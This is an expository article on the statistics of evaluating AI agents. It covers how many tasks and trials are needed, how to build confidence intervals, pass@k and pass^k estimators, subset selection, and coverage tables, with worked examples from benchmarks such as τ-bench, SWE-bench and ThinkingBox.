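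Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing the number of questions and the standard error with every score. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), which ran agents on samples from several task sets, reports margins of error of 1 to 14 points. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) concludes that the results often do not show which of two agents with neighboring ranks is better.

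The margin of error accounts only for chance, not for bias from wrong answer keys. It is also valid only if the tasks are a random sample of the work that matters, which is rarely true when people choose and write the tasks by hand.

### Comparing two agents

A tester comparing two agents can make two kinds of mistake: reporting a difference that does not exist, or missing one that does. By convention, testers accept a 5% chance of the first mistake (the *significance level*) and want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the size they care about (the *power*). If each agent gets its own random set of tasks, the number of tasks per agent is

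n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true success rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% power.

Suppose a new version of an agent raises the success rate from 40% to 70%. The formula gives 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.21)/0.09, or about 40 tasks per version. For a rise from 60% to 65%, it gives about 1,470 tasks per version, or 2,940 trials in total.

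Giving both versions the same tasks saves most of this work. Many tasks are easy for both versions or too hard for both, and these do not help to tell the versions apart. Suppose the results of the 60% and 65% versions combine like this:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 55% of tasks | 5% |
| Old version fails | 10% | 30% |

The versions disagree on only 15% of tasks. To compare them, score each task +1 if only the new version passes, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 if they agree. The average of these scores is the difference in success rate, δ = 0.05. If d is the share of tasks on which the versions disagree, the variance is d − δ², and the number of tasks is

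n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

With d = 0.15, this gives about 460 tasks, or 920 trials for the two versions together. That is less than a third of the number needed with separate sets.

The saving depends on d, which a team can estimate from an earlier comparison. If the two versions' results were unrelated, they would disagree on 47% of tasks, and the formula would give 1,470 again. Some of the disagreement comes from luck in individual trials, and running each task several times can reduce it.

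Miller uses a more general version of this formula to calculate that detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions, and suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000. But the calculation assumes that a model always gets the same score on a given question. In another of Miller's examples, models sometimes pass and sometimes fail the same question. With that much variation and one trial per question, the formula gives about 3,900 questions. So 1,000 tasks may not be enough to detect small differences between agents.

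The usual test for comparing passes and failures on the same tasks is McNemar's, which uses only the tasks where one version passed and the other failed. Suppose a team runs both versions on 50 tasks, and the new version passes 9 that the old one failed and fails 2 that the old one passed. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one. The exact form of the test gives a 6.5% chance of a split at least as uneven as 9 to 2, which misses the 5% threshold. The *mid-p* form counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 3.9%, which meets it. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the mid-p form needs considerably fewer pairs than the exact form to reach the same power. The team should choose the form before seeing the results, because in this example the choice determines whether the difference counts as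 significant.

### Are 20 to 50 tasks enough to start with?

Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures. Early changes to an agent often have large effects, which a small set can detect. A more mature agent may need a larger and harder set.

The table below uses the formulas to check this advice roughly. It assumes that the old version passes 40% of tasks, that both versions do the same tasks, and that the new version fails 5% of all tasks that the old one passed. The last column gives the smallest improvement a team would detect 80% of the time.

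| Number of tasks | Margin around a score of 40% or 60% | Smallest detectable improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 points | 36 points |
| 50 | 14 points | 20 points |
| 100 | 10 points | 13 points |
| 200 | 7 points | 8 points |
| 500 | 4 points | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 3 points |

Under the same assumptions, detecting the rise from 40% to 70% takes about 27 tasks. Anthropic's advice is therefore sound for an agent that still fails often and improves in large steps, though 20 tasks are too few even for this rise. A small set is also useful for finding bugs that are clear without a significance test, such as an agent closing a support ticket without making the refund.

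The advice becomes risky when a team keeps using its first 50 tasks to approve later, smaller changes. With 50 shared tasks, the team would detect the rise from 60% to 65% only about 15% of the time, and it would miss a fall of the same size just as often as it would miss the rise. So "no significant difference" on such a set is very weak evidence that a change did no harm.

### Intervals for small sets

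The usual margin of error can give impossible results when a set is small. If an agent passes 27 of 30 tasks, the standard error is 0.055 and the 95% interval runs from 79% to 101%. If it passes all 30, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though 30 passes can't prove that the agent never fails.

The trouble is that the formula uses the observed rate to estimate its own uncertainty. Wilson's interval avoids this by considering each possible true rate in turn, and keeping those for which the observed result lies within 1.96 standard errors, calculated from the true rate. This leads to

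[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the observed rate and z is 1.96. For 27 passes in 30, Wilson's interval is 74% to 97%. For 30 in 30, it is 89% to 100%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated results. They chose true success rates at random between 0 and 1, generated many sets of 3 to 100 results from each, and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. The usual 95% intervals, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples, contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 results, and less often with smaller sets.

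Resampling the results, a method called the bootstrap, did not solve the problem, because if an agent passes all 30 tasks, every resample also has 30 passes. Wilson's interval performed well, as did a Bayesian interval that starts with all success rates equally likely. For 27 passes in 30, the Bayesian interval runs from 74% to 96%, almost the same as Wilson's.

Bowyer and colleagues present this as a criticism of Miller's approach, but they disagree with him less than their title suggests. Miller recommends the usual formula for tests with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works with thousands. At 300 passes in 500, the usual formula and Wilson's both give 56% to 64%. But the usual formula is least reliable when a set is small and the pass rate is high. Many agent task sets have only tens or hundreds of tasks, and the better agents pass most of them. Wilson's interval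 is a reasonable default because it works at least as well on large sets and is available in standard statistics software.

When two agents are tested on the same small set of tasks, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that pairs their results task by task. It can also estimate the probability that one agent is better than the other, which is usually what the team wants to know.

### Ruling out rare failures

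An agent that passes 97% of its tasks may still do something unacceptable in the remaining 3%, such as refunding the wrong customer. Suppose a team tests for this and sees no such failure. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

r ≈ 3/n

If an agent has no failures in *n* cases, the team can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This is the *rule of three*, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With no failures in 300 cases, the limit is about 1%, and with none in 50, it is about 6%. For an agent that handles 10,000 requests a month, these limits correspond to about 100 and 600 failures a month. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula for other levels of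 confidence. At 99%, for example, the 3 becomes about 4.6, so ruling out a 1% failure rate takes about 460 cases with no failures.

A single failure in 300 tasks raises the upper limit on the true failure rate to about 1.6%, so a team that wanted to show a rate below 1% would need a larger test. If the team fixes the bug, it needs to test the corrected agent on new tasks rather than drop the failure from the count, because the old tasks include the one it fixed the agent to pass.

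The rule applies only if the cases are independent and each gives the agent a real chance to fail. Running 30 tasks ten times each does not provide 300 independent cases. A test of how often an agent refunds the wrong customer needs cases that involve refunds, preferably with several customers the agent could mistake for one another. Adding 300 questions about opening hours would lower the calculated limit without making the agent safer.

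A clean record also depends on what the grader checks. A grader that checks only the requested refund would report no collateral changes in 300 trials even if the agent made one every time. Medical researchers have the same problem with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study that reports no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied.

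### When tasks resemble one another

All the calculations so far assume independent tasks. Zhou and colleagues made WebArena's 812 tasks from 241 templates, about 3.4 per template on average. For instance, changing the product in their question about when the user last bought shampoo creates a new task. An agent that can find one purchase date can probably find another, so the second task adds less information than an unrelated one would.

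The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how closely results from the same template agree. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different templates, and 1 if the agent always passes or fails the whole group. With m tasks per template, clustering multiplies the variance of the score by the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.5 in WebArena, the design effect is 1 + 2.37 × 0.5 = 2.18. The 812 tasks then provide as much information as about 370 independent ones (812/2.18). At a success rate of 60%, the margin of error grows from 3.4 to 5 percentage points.

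The value of 0.5 is an assumption, and real correlations vary widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports a correlation of about 0.74 for math problems from the same template, measured with a small model, and a typical value of 0.034 for coding tasks from the same repository in SWE-bench Verified. WebArena's 812 tasks would be worth about 295 independent ones if tasks from the same template were as correlated as the math problems, and about 750 if they were only as correlated as the coding tasks.

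Even a small correlation between tasks in the same group matters when the groups are large. Qiu found that 40 SWE-bench tasks from only two repositories were about as informative as 26 chosen at random. Spreading the 40 tasks over eight repositories worked slightly better than choosing them at random, because random samples sometimes contain too many tasks from one repository.

Clustering also limits what a task generator can achieve. With T templates, the number of effective tasks can never exceed T/ρ, however many tasks the program makes from each. Rana and Ivanov's 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks come from 29 workflow patterns. If the correlation within a pattern were 0.5, they would be worth about 53 independent tasks, and generating a million more from the same patterns would raise that number only to 58. Writing a thirtieth pattern would help more. (This applies to a team that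 wants to know how the agent handles purchasing work in general. If only those 29 patterns matter, differences between them are not a source of error.)

To calculate a margin from clustered results, Miller recommends adding a term for pairs of tasks in the same group:

SE²_clustered = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two tasks, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every pair from the same group, counting each pair in both orders. When scores within a group tend to be similar, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, this adjustment made the standard error of an Anthropic model's score about three times as large. The same calculation works for comparing two agents, using the differences between their scores.

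This correction needs enough groups to estimate how much they differ. Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals were still too narrow on small sets. Qiu tried a related method, resampling whole groups. When all 40 tasks in a SWE-bench sample came from one repository, the intervals never contained the agent's score on the full set. Such a sample has no information about how much repositories differ, so Qiu estimated the correlation from ten other agents' published results and used it to widen the usual intervals. These then contained the full-set score about 94% to 95% of the time.

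*WebArena Verified* averages the results within each template and then across templates, so that a template with many versions does not dominate the score. The margin of error still depends mainly on the number of templates, because the averaging does not add independent evidence.

### Running only part of a set

Running hundreds of tasks after every change can be expensive, so teams often want to run only a subset. Several studies have looked for good subsets by using many agents' published results to check what each subset would have shown. The best subset depends on whether the team wants to estimate a score, rank agents or find failures.

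Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, compared 14 ways of choosing tasks from ten task sets, plus one based on other agents' past results. These are some of their results for 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified:

| How the 100 tasks were chosen | Typical error in the success rate | Failures found |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.3 points | 27 |
| In turn from categories such as repository and length | 1.8 points | 29 |
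| Those that past agents passed about half the time | 12.6 points | 40 |
| Those that a language model rated hardest on several factors | 25.8 points | 53 |

Choosing the hardest tasks nearly doubled the number of failures found, which helps a developer looking for bugs, but it also made the agents look far worse than they were. Choosing by category had the lowest error on five of the ten sets, but on a set of programming contest problems its error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random selection. Random selection has no built-in bias, and the standard error formula predicts its accuracy well, so it is the safest default for estimating a score. It still needs enough tasks, since its typical error was 10.8 points with 10 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks.

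Tasks of medium difficulty are more informative for ranking agents. If 50 of 100 agents pass a task, it separates 2,500 pairs of agents, but if 95 pass, it separates only 475. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) therefore kept only tasks that 30% to 70% of past agents had passed. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks in seven sets and preserved the rankings well, usually better than random selection. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, however, random subsets of the same size did equally well on average. The method also needs results from at least five to ten agents on the full set, and about fifteen for a stable selection, which most teams testing their own agent will not have at first.

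Testing only on medium-difficulty tasks preserves the ranking of agents but distorts their scores, because leaving out the easy tasks lowers a strong agent's success rate. Ndzomga recommends reporting only the ranking from such a subset. WebArena Verified Hard, a selection of 137 difficult tasks, reduces the cost of a run by 83%. The same caution applies to it, because a score on those tasks does not estimate the score on all 812 tasks.

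Tasks that nearly every agent passes can still be worth keeping. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), at least 95% of the tested systems passed each of 28 tasks, 26 of which involved resisting unsafe pressure or reporting misconduct. These tasks do little to help rank systems, but a team that dropped them would not notice if a new version started failing them.

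The percentage of tasks a subset needs varies widely between benchmarks. *cua-speedrun* (2026) looked for the smallest subsets that consistently preserved the ranking of computer-use agents. The subsets it found contained 50 of 295 OSWorld tasks, 26 of 143 CUA-World tasks, 38 of 184 MyPCBench tasks and 52 of 63 OSWorld2 tasks. These range from 17% to 83% of the full sets, but the largest subset has only twice as many tasks as the smallest.

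Huang asked how much of a task set a team must run to reach the same conclusion about two agents as it would from the full set. Huang counted a partial run as sufficient only if it rarely gave the wrong answer, covered every group of tasks roughly in proportion, and left at most a quarter of comparisons undecided. AppWorld needed 15% of its tasks, τ-bench 25% and SWE-bench Verified 90%. SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 coding tasks, did not meet these conditions even at 95%.

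For SWE-bench Lite, the share of tasks needed depended heavily on how large a lead an agent needed to count as better. When the lead had to be more than 5 points, 55% of the tasks were enough, and with a 10-point threshold, 35% were. The strict rule about covering each repository also explains some of the high percentages. With no minimum lead, loosening that rule by one task per repository made 75% of the tasks sufficient.

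A conclusion drawn from a subset can also match the full set's result and still be wrong. If no minimum lead is required, an agent that passes one more task out of 500 counts as better, although chance could easily produce that difference. For such a pair, running the remaining tasks would reproduce the leaderboard's order but would not show which agent is better.

Running the cheapest tasks first is a poor way to save money. Huang tried this on τ-bench and found that the cheapest quarter of the tasks cost only 11.5% as much as the full set. But tasks chosen this way never covered airline, retail and telecom in the required proportions, and they led to several wrong conclusions about which agent was better. A team with a limited budget would do better to choose tasks at random within each of these groups and run both agents on the same tasks.

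## How many times should each task be run?

An agent's score is uncertain because it depends on which tasks the author happened to write, since some are harder than others, and because the same agent can pass a task in one trial and fail it in the next. Adding tasks reduces both kinds of uncertainty, but running more trials of the same tasks reduces only the second.

With n tasks and K trials of each, the variance of the average success rate is

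Var(average) = (1/n) × (Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/K)

Here p is the agent's true success rate on one task. Var(p) measures how much that rate differs between tasks, and E[p(1 − p)] is the variance of a single trial, averaged over tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive this assuming that tasks are drawn at random from a larger population and that trials do not influence one another.

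Take an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on half of the tasks and 30% of the time on the other half. Its average is 60%, Var(p) is 0.09 and E[p(1 − p)] is 0.15. With one trial per task, the bracket is 0.24. With four it falls to 0.1275, and no number of trials can bring it below 0.09. For 100 tasks, the 95% margins of error are:

| Trials per task | Value of the bracket | Margin for a claim about all tasks of this kind | Margin for a claim about these 100 tasks |
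|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 9.6 points | 7.6 points |
| 4 | 0.1275 | 7.0 points | 3.8 points |
| 20 | 0.0975 | 6.1 points | 1.7 points |
| Unlimited | 0.09 | 5.9 points | 0 |

The Var(p) term doesn't apply when the claim is only about these 100 tasks. A team can therefore find out whether an update made its agent worse on a fixed set of tasks by running enough trials. Predicting how the agent will handle next month's refund requests requires the wider margins, because the team's tasks are only a sample of such requests.

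A common mistake is to treat 100 tasks with four trials each as 400 independent results. This gives a margin of 4.8 points, which is too narrow for a claim about all tasks of this kind and too wide for a claim about these 100. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) recommends this calculation for confidence intervals, although it later correctly separates the variance between tasks from the variance between trials. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 trials of each, the mistake shrank the standard error from 7.3 points to 2.5. Dividing the standard deviation of the tasks' success rates by √n, where n is the number of tasks, gives a standard error that includes both sources of variance.

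### How much do agents vary?

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open-weight models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using two kinds of agent software and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. The study ran each combination ten times, and the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores still varied at temperature zero, because rounding and the way servers batch requests can change a model's output.

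A small difference early in a trial can change the result. In one task at temperature zero, two trials began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. Then one agent wrote "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other wrote "Let me check the Django source code". The first agent looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

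Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that with typical variation, detecting a 2-point difference between agents takes about 9 runs of the full 500-task set per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes about 36. These figures apply to comparisons on those 500 tasks. Even 36 runs can't show that an agent is better at fixing bugs in general if the tasks happen to suit it.

An agent's average score can also be steady while its results on individual tasks vary. In *AgentLens* (2026), one coding agent's overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale across five runs. Yet 16 of the 32 test cases passed a formal check in some runs and failed it in others, although the paper describes these unstable cases as a small set. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran five agents five times on 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam. Depending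 on the agent, 18% to 46% of the tasks moved between pass, partial credit and fail. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) compared many configurations on four tasks. Differences between repeated runs of the same configuration accounted for 53.9% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts.

Mustahsan and colleagues propose reporting the intraclass correlation beside the success rate. Here, this is the share of the variance in single trials that comes from differences between tasks. For the agent in the table, it is 0.09/0.24 = 0.375. On the hardest questions in GAIA, it was 0.304 for GPT-4o and 0.629 for GPT-5. The researchers advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if the correlation rises too, but that rule can mislead. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time on every task has a correlation of zero because its success rate doesn't vary between tasks, yet it is more dependable than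 the agent in the table.

### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Two other measures, pass^k and pass@k, describe repeated trials more directly. Pass^k is the chance that all k trials of a task succeed, and pass@k is the chance that at least one does, each averaged over tasks. For a single task with true success rate p, these chances are pᵏ and 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench, while pass@k is an older measure from code generation.

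Nobody knows p, so a tester has to estimate both from c successes in n trials of a task (n now counts trials). Imagine choosing k of the n trials at random. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to do this, with C(n, k) = 0 if k is larger than n. Of these choices, C(c, k) contain only successes and C(n − c, k) contain only failures. The estimates for the task are therefore

pass^k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

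pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Every choice consists of k different trials, and the probability that all of them succeed is pᵏ. The average over all choices therefore also has expected value pᵏ, so the estimate of pass^k is unbiased. The same argument works for pass@k.

With 6 successes in 8 trials, the estimate of pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. Raising 6/8 to the fourth power gives a higher figure, 32%, because it amounts to drawing four trials with replacement, which can count the same success more than once.

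An agent with a true success rate of 75% has a 32% chance of passing four times in a row. Over many sets of 8 trials, the unbiased estimate averages 32%, but the shortcut averages 39%. The shortcut gives 32% only when the agent passes exactly 6 of the 8 trials, and the number of passes varies from set to set.

The tester should calculate either measure for each task before averaging. The agent with rates of 90% and 30% has a pass^4 of 33%, but raising its 60% average to the fourth power gives only 13%. Anthropic's example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials and has a 42% chance of passing three in a row assumes that the agent is equally good at every task. If it always passes three quarters of the tasks and never passes the rest, pass^k and pass@k are both 75% for every k. Real agents fall somewhere in between. GPT-4o's success rate on the retail tasks in τ-bench was about 61%, and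 its pass^8 was about 25%, compared with the 2% it would have had if its success rate were the same on every task.

### Twenty trials of each ThinkingBox task

These measures can differ widely. In Microsoft's August 2026 results for ThinkingBox, with 20 trials of each of its 507 tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 65% of all trials. It passed 91% of the tasks at least once but only 25% of them every time. It passed 334 tasks in some trials and failed them in others.

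The table below adds results for newer models from the revised paper by Li and colleagues. The pass^20 column gives the share of tasks that the agent passed in all 20 trials, which is the unbiased estimate of pass^k when k equals the number of trials.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 160 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% | 334 |
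| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% | 129 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% | 408 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (August) | 37.9% | 70.0% | 13.8% | 285 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 37.7% | 84.2% | 3.2% | 411 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 had nearly the same average in August, but Claude Opus 4.6 passed 70 tasks every time and Kimi-K2.6 passed only 16. Kimi-K2.6 solved 72 more tasks at least once. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differ in the same way, and by more. The revised paper gives Claude Opus 4.6 a lower average, 32.1%, so its average no longer matches Kimi-K2.6's.

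Li and colleagues report a higher pass^20 of 30.62% for GPT-5.4 because they use the shortcut, which counts a task that the agent passed 19 times out of 20 as 0.36 instead of 0. They chose it because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k successes, which makes weak agents hard to tell apart. However, their 47.53% for Claude Opus 5 is the unbiased figure (241 of 507 tasks), so the two published numbers are not comparable. A smaller k would make the shortcut unnecessary, because with 20 trials the unbiased estimate of pass^5 is above zero for any task with at least five successes.

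Even 20 trials give only a rough estimate of an agent's success rate on a single task. If the agent passes all of them, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 86%, and if it fails all of them, as high as 14%.

Errors outside the agent also have a large effect on pass^k. Li and colleagues count system errors as failed trials. If such errors end 1% of trials, a perfect agent will pass 20 in a row only 82% of the time. Sediqin and colleagues leave out trials that failed for reasons such as a crashed environment. That makes sense for measuring the agent alone, but a company whose customers would face the same crashes should count them.

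Trials that share conditions make pass^k harder to interpret. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that shared variation can raise pass^k but never lower it, compared with independent trials with the same average success rate. For example, suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time when the servers are quiet and 50% when they are busy, and the two conditions are equally common. Its average is 70%, so independent trials would give a pass^4 of 24%. If all four trials run under the same conditions, pass^4 is 36%. Spreading the trials over different times gives a better estimate for customers who come back on different days.

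### Which measure suits which use?

For most purposes, pass@1 should be the main figure, because it estimates how often a request will succeed the first time. Running more trials makes this estimate more precise without changing what it means.

A high pass@k is useful only if something can recognize the successful attempt and the failed ones do no harm. A coding agent can write five repairs and keep the one that passes the tests. An agent that issues refunds can't work this way. Each evaluation trial starts from clean records, but a second attempt in a real shop starts from the records the first one left, which may include a refund to the wrong card.

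For customer service, pass^k is more informative, because customers keep making similar requests and each failure affects someone. It is also less likely to mislead than a separate consistency score, because an agent can be consistent by failing the same tasks every time, which does not raise its pass^k. On Princeton's cleaned set of τ-bench airline tasks, an agent with 32.1% accuracy scored 0.69 for consistent outcomes, while one with 65.4% accuracy scored 0.31. Reports should state k, since pass^4 and pass^20 are not comparable.

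The measures can also show whether a model has become more reliable or can solve new tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after training on tasks similar to those in ThinkingBox. Its average success rate rose by 4 to 15 points in all five business areas, and its pass^k rose too. But the differences in pass@5 and pass@20 were too small to distinguish from chance. The training seems to have made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve, without enabling it to solve many new ones. In the banking area, its success rate rose on 69 tasks but fell on 28.

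### Dividing a budget between tasks and trials

If a team can afford B trials in total, then B = nK, and the variance of the average becomes

Var(p)/n + E[p(1 − p)]/B

The second term depends only on the total number of trials, so making n as large as possible reduces the variance most. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that each variant of a coding task should be run once. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues with 400 trials and a Var(p) five times as large as E[p(1 − p)], running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each. Once a team has used all its tasks, it can reduce the variance further only by running each task more times.

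This assumes that another task costs no more than another trial, but someone has to write the task. If writing a task costs a and running a trial costs b, the lowest variance for the money comes from about

K = √((a/b) × E[p(1 − p)]/Var(p))

trials per task. For the agent with rates of 90% and 30%, a $40 task and a $1 trial give a K of about 8. If the team will use the tasks in 40 evaluations, the writing cost is only $1 per task each time, and K falls to about 1. A team that expects to reuse its tasks should therefore spend more on writing them than a single test would justify.

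One trial per task is not enough to measure consistency, though, since estimating pass^k requires at least k trials. Mustahsan and colleagues found that their estimates of the intraclass correlation settled after 8 to 16 trials on structured tasks but took 32 or more on complex reasoning. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports 52 runs of each pairing of coding agent and model on a single task. Those runs show in detail how the pairings vary on that task, but not how they vary on others. A reasonable compromise is to run every task once or twice for routine comparisons, and to run the tasks where failure would be serious 10 to 20 times before a release.

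Some tasks can get more extra trials than others. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) starts with a few pilot trials of each task and then gives more trials to those with the most varied results. Ideally, the number of trials for a task is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is its probability of success. If half of the tasks always end the same way and the other half succeed 50% of the time, this allocation halves the variance for a claim about this set of tasks, compared with splitting the same total equally.

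But pooling the pilot and later trials would bias the result. An agent with a true pass rate of 90% will usually pass two pilot trials, and if the team then stops testing, the estimate stays at 100%. *Speculative Evaluation* avoids this bias by averaging the pilot and later results with weights chosen before the test. This method requires at least one later trial for every task.

Some uncertainty remains no matter how a team divides its trials among tasks of one kind. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) shows that when models rank differently on different task sets, even an unlimited number of tasks from one set cannot give a reliable general ranking. Spreading the same number of tasks over more sets makes the ranking more reliable if the sets are similarly informative and require no extra resources to set up.

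## What should the tasks cover?

A score applies only to the kinds of work in the task set, however many tasks the set contains. ThinkingBox covers five kinds of business, and an agent's success can differ widely between them. In Microsoft's August results, GPT-5.2 passed 70% of its retail trials but only 22% of its auto insurance trials.

| Model | Retail | Auto insurance | Travel | Online bank | Consulting | Average |
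|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 63% | 68% | 65% | 55% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 58% | 60% | 54% | 51% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70% | 22% | 54% | 51% | 34% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75% | 15% | 29% | 38% | 34% | 38% |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 look equally good on retail tasks alone, but GPT-5.2 fails most insurance tasks. Adding a thousand retail tasks would make both retail scores more precise, but it wouldn't show this weakness.

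The overall average also depends on how many tasks each group contains. τ³-bench has 50 airline, 114 retail, 114 telecom and 97 banking tasks, according to *MultiVerse* (2026). An average over all 375 tasks gives retail more than twice the weight of airline, only because there are more retail tasks. Testers should therefore report a score for each group.

A set can also have gaps within one kind of business. In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, Yadav (2026) broke an airline agent in seven ways to check whether τ²-bench's tasks would reveal the damage. One change removed the tool that cancels reservations. Seven of the 50 tasks involved that tool, and the agent had been passing three of them. It now failed all three, but its total rose from 25 to 27 because it happened to do better on other tasks. When Yadav removed a tool from a retail agent,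 six tasks that had passed now failed, but the total rose from 20 to 21 of 48.

A fault can lower the score only through tasks it affects that the agent used to pass. If b of the N tasks in a set meet both conditions, the fault can lower the score by at most b/N. For the missing cancellation tool, the limit is 3/50, or 6 percentage points, which random variation can easily hide. Even this estimate may be too high, because when Yadav ran the seven tasks three more times each, the intact agent passed only 3 of 21 trials and the agent without the tool passed none.

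Yadav also had a model write 90 airline tasks from the policy, three for each of the 30 requirements it had found. Of the 50 handwritten tasks, 13 involve the rule about canceling within 24 hours, but none of the 90 do, so they could not show what happened when Yadav deleted that rule.

### A coverage table for a refund agent

A team can look for gaps in coverage by listing the situations its agent must handle and counting the tasks that contain each one. The list can start with the tools that change records and the rules in the policy. For each rule, it should include a request that just meets its condition, one that just misses it, and any exception. The team then adds unusual starting records, problems with the customer's information, tool errors, and requests the agent should refuse.

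Here is part of such a table for the online shop, with counts from an imaginary set of 50 tasks. One task can count in several rows.

| What to cover | Example | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool: refund | Refund a kettle | 34 |
| Tool: exchange | Exchange a white mug for a blue one | 12 |
| Tool: cancel order | Cancel an order that has not shipped | 0 |
| Rule: returns within 30 days | Request on day 30, so refund | 9 |
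| Just outside the rule | Request on day 31, so refuse | 3 |
| Exception to the rule | Faulty kettle on day 45, so refund | 0 |
| Starting state | The shop has already refunded one item in the order | 2 |
| Missing information | The customer has two cards and names neither | 4 |
| Contradictory information | The customer says she paid $15, but the order says $12.50 | 1 |
| Tool error | The refund goes through, but the tool reports a timeout | 0 |
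| Request to refuse | Refund to a stranger's card | 3 |

Coverage is the share of rows with at least one task, here 8/11, or 73%. The team should also calculate it separately for each kind of row. This set covers two of the three tools but no tool errors.

A tool should count as covered only if the correct result requires the agent to use it, and a rule only if breaking it would make the agent fail a task. The team can check this as Yadav did, by removing the tool or rule and seeing whether any task that used to pass now fails.

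The list of rules can be long. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system that blocks tool calls that break a policy, expresses the enforceable parts of the retail, airline and telecom policies in τ²-bench as 45 rules for 43 tools. Testing a permitted and a forbidden request for each rule would take 90 cases, though one task can include several cases. Rules about what the agent tells the customer would add more cases.

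Combining coverage figures can hide a gap. If a set covers four kinds of row completely and a fifth not at all, the ordinary average is 80%. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents after each change, instead combines its five coverage measures with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the fifth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. This is a better warning, but the list of empty rows is more useful because it shows the team which tasks to write.

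Tool errors deserve particular attention. When Microsoft sorted the failed ThinkingBox trials by main cause, an average of 77.5% failed because the agent did not recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful lookup. Developers often leave such situations untested. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined how well the tests in real agent software cover points where the program's next step depends on a model's output. The tests fully covered 15 of 30 policy checks but only 14 of 98 decisions about how to direct the agent's work, and 62 of those 98 were not covered at all.

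### Combining conditions

An agent may handle a gift card and a late request correctly on their own but make a mistake when a customer has both. The coverage table counts each condition separately, so it would not show whether any task combines them.

*A Matter of TASTE* measures one kind of combination, the order in which a reference solution uses its tools. It generates plausible sequences of tools, then writes a task around each. The new tasks contain more than twice as many distinct tool combinations as the τ²-bench tasks they extend. Gemini-3-Flash scored 82% to 94% on the three original domains and 28% to 61% on the new tasks. The added combinations explain only part of this drop, because the method also made the customers less cooperative and added misleading records.

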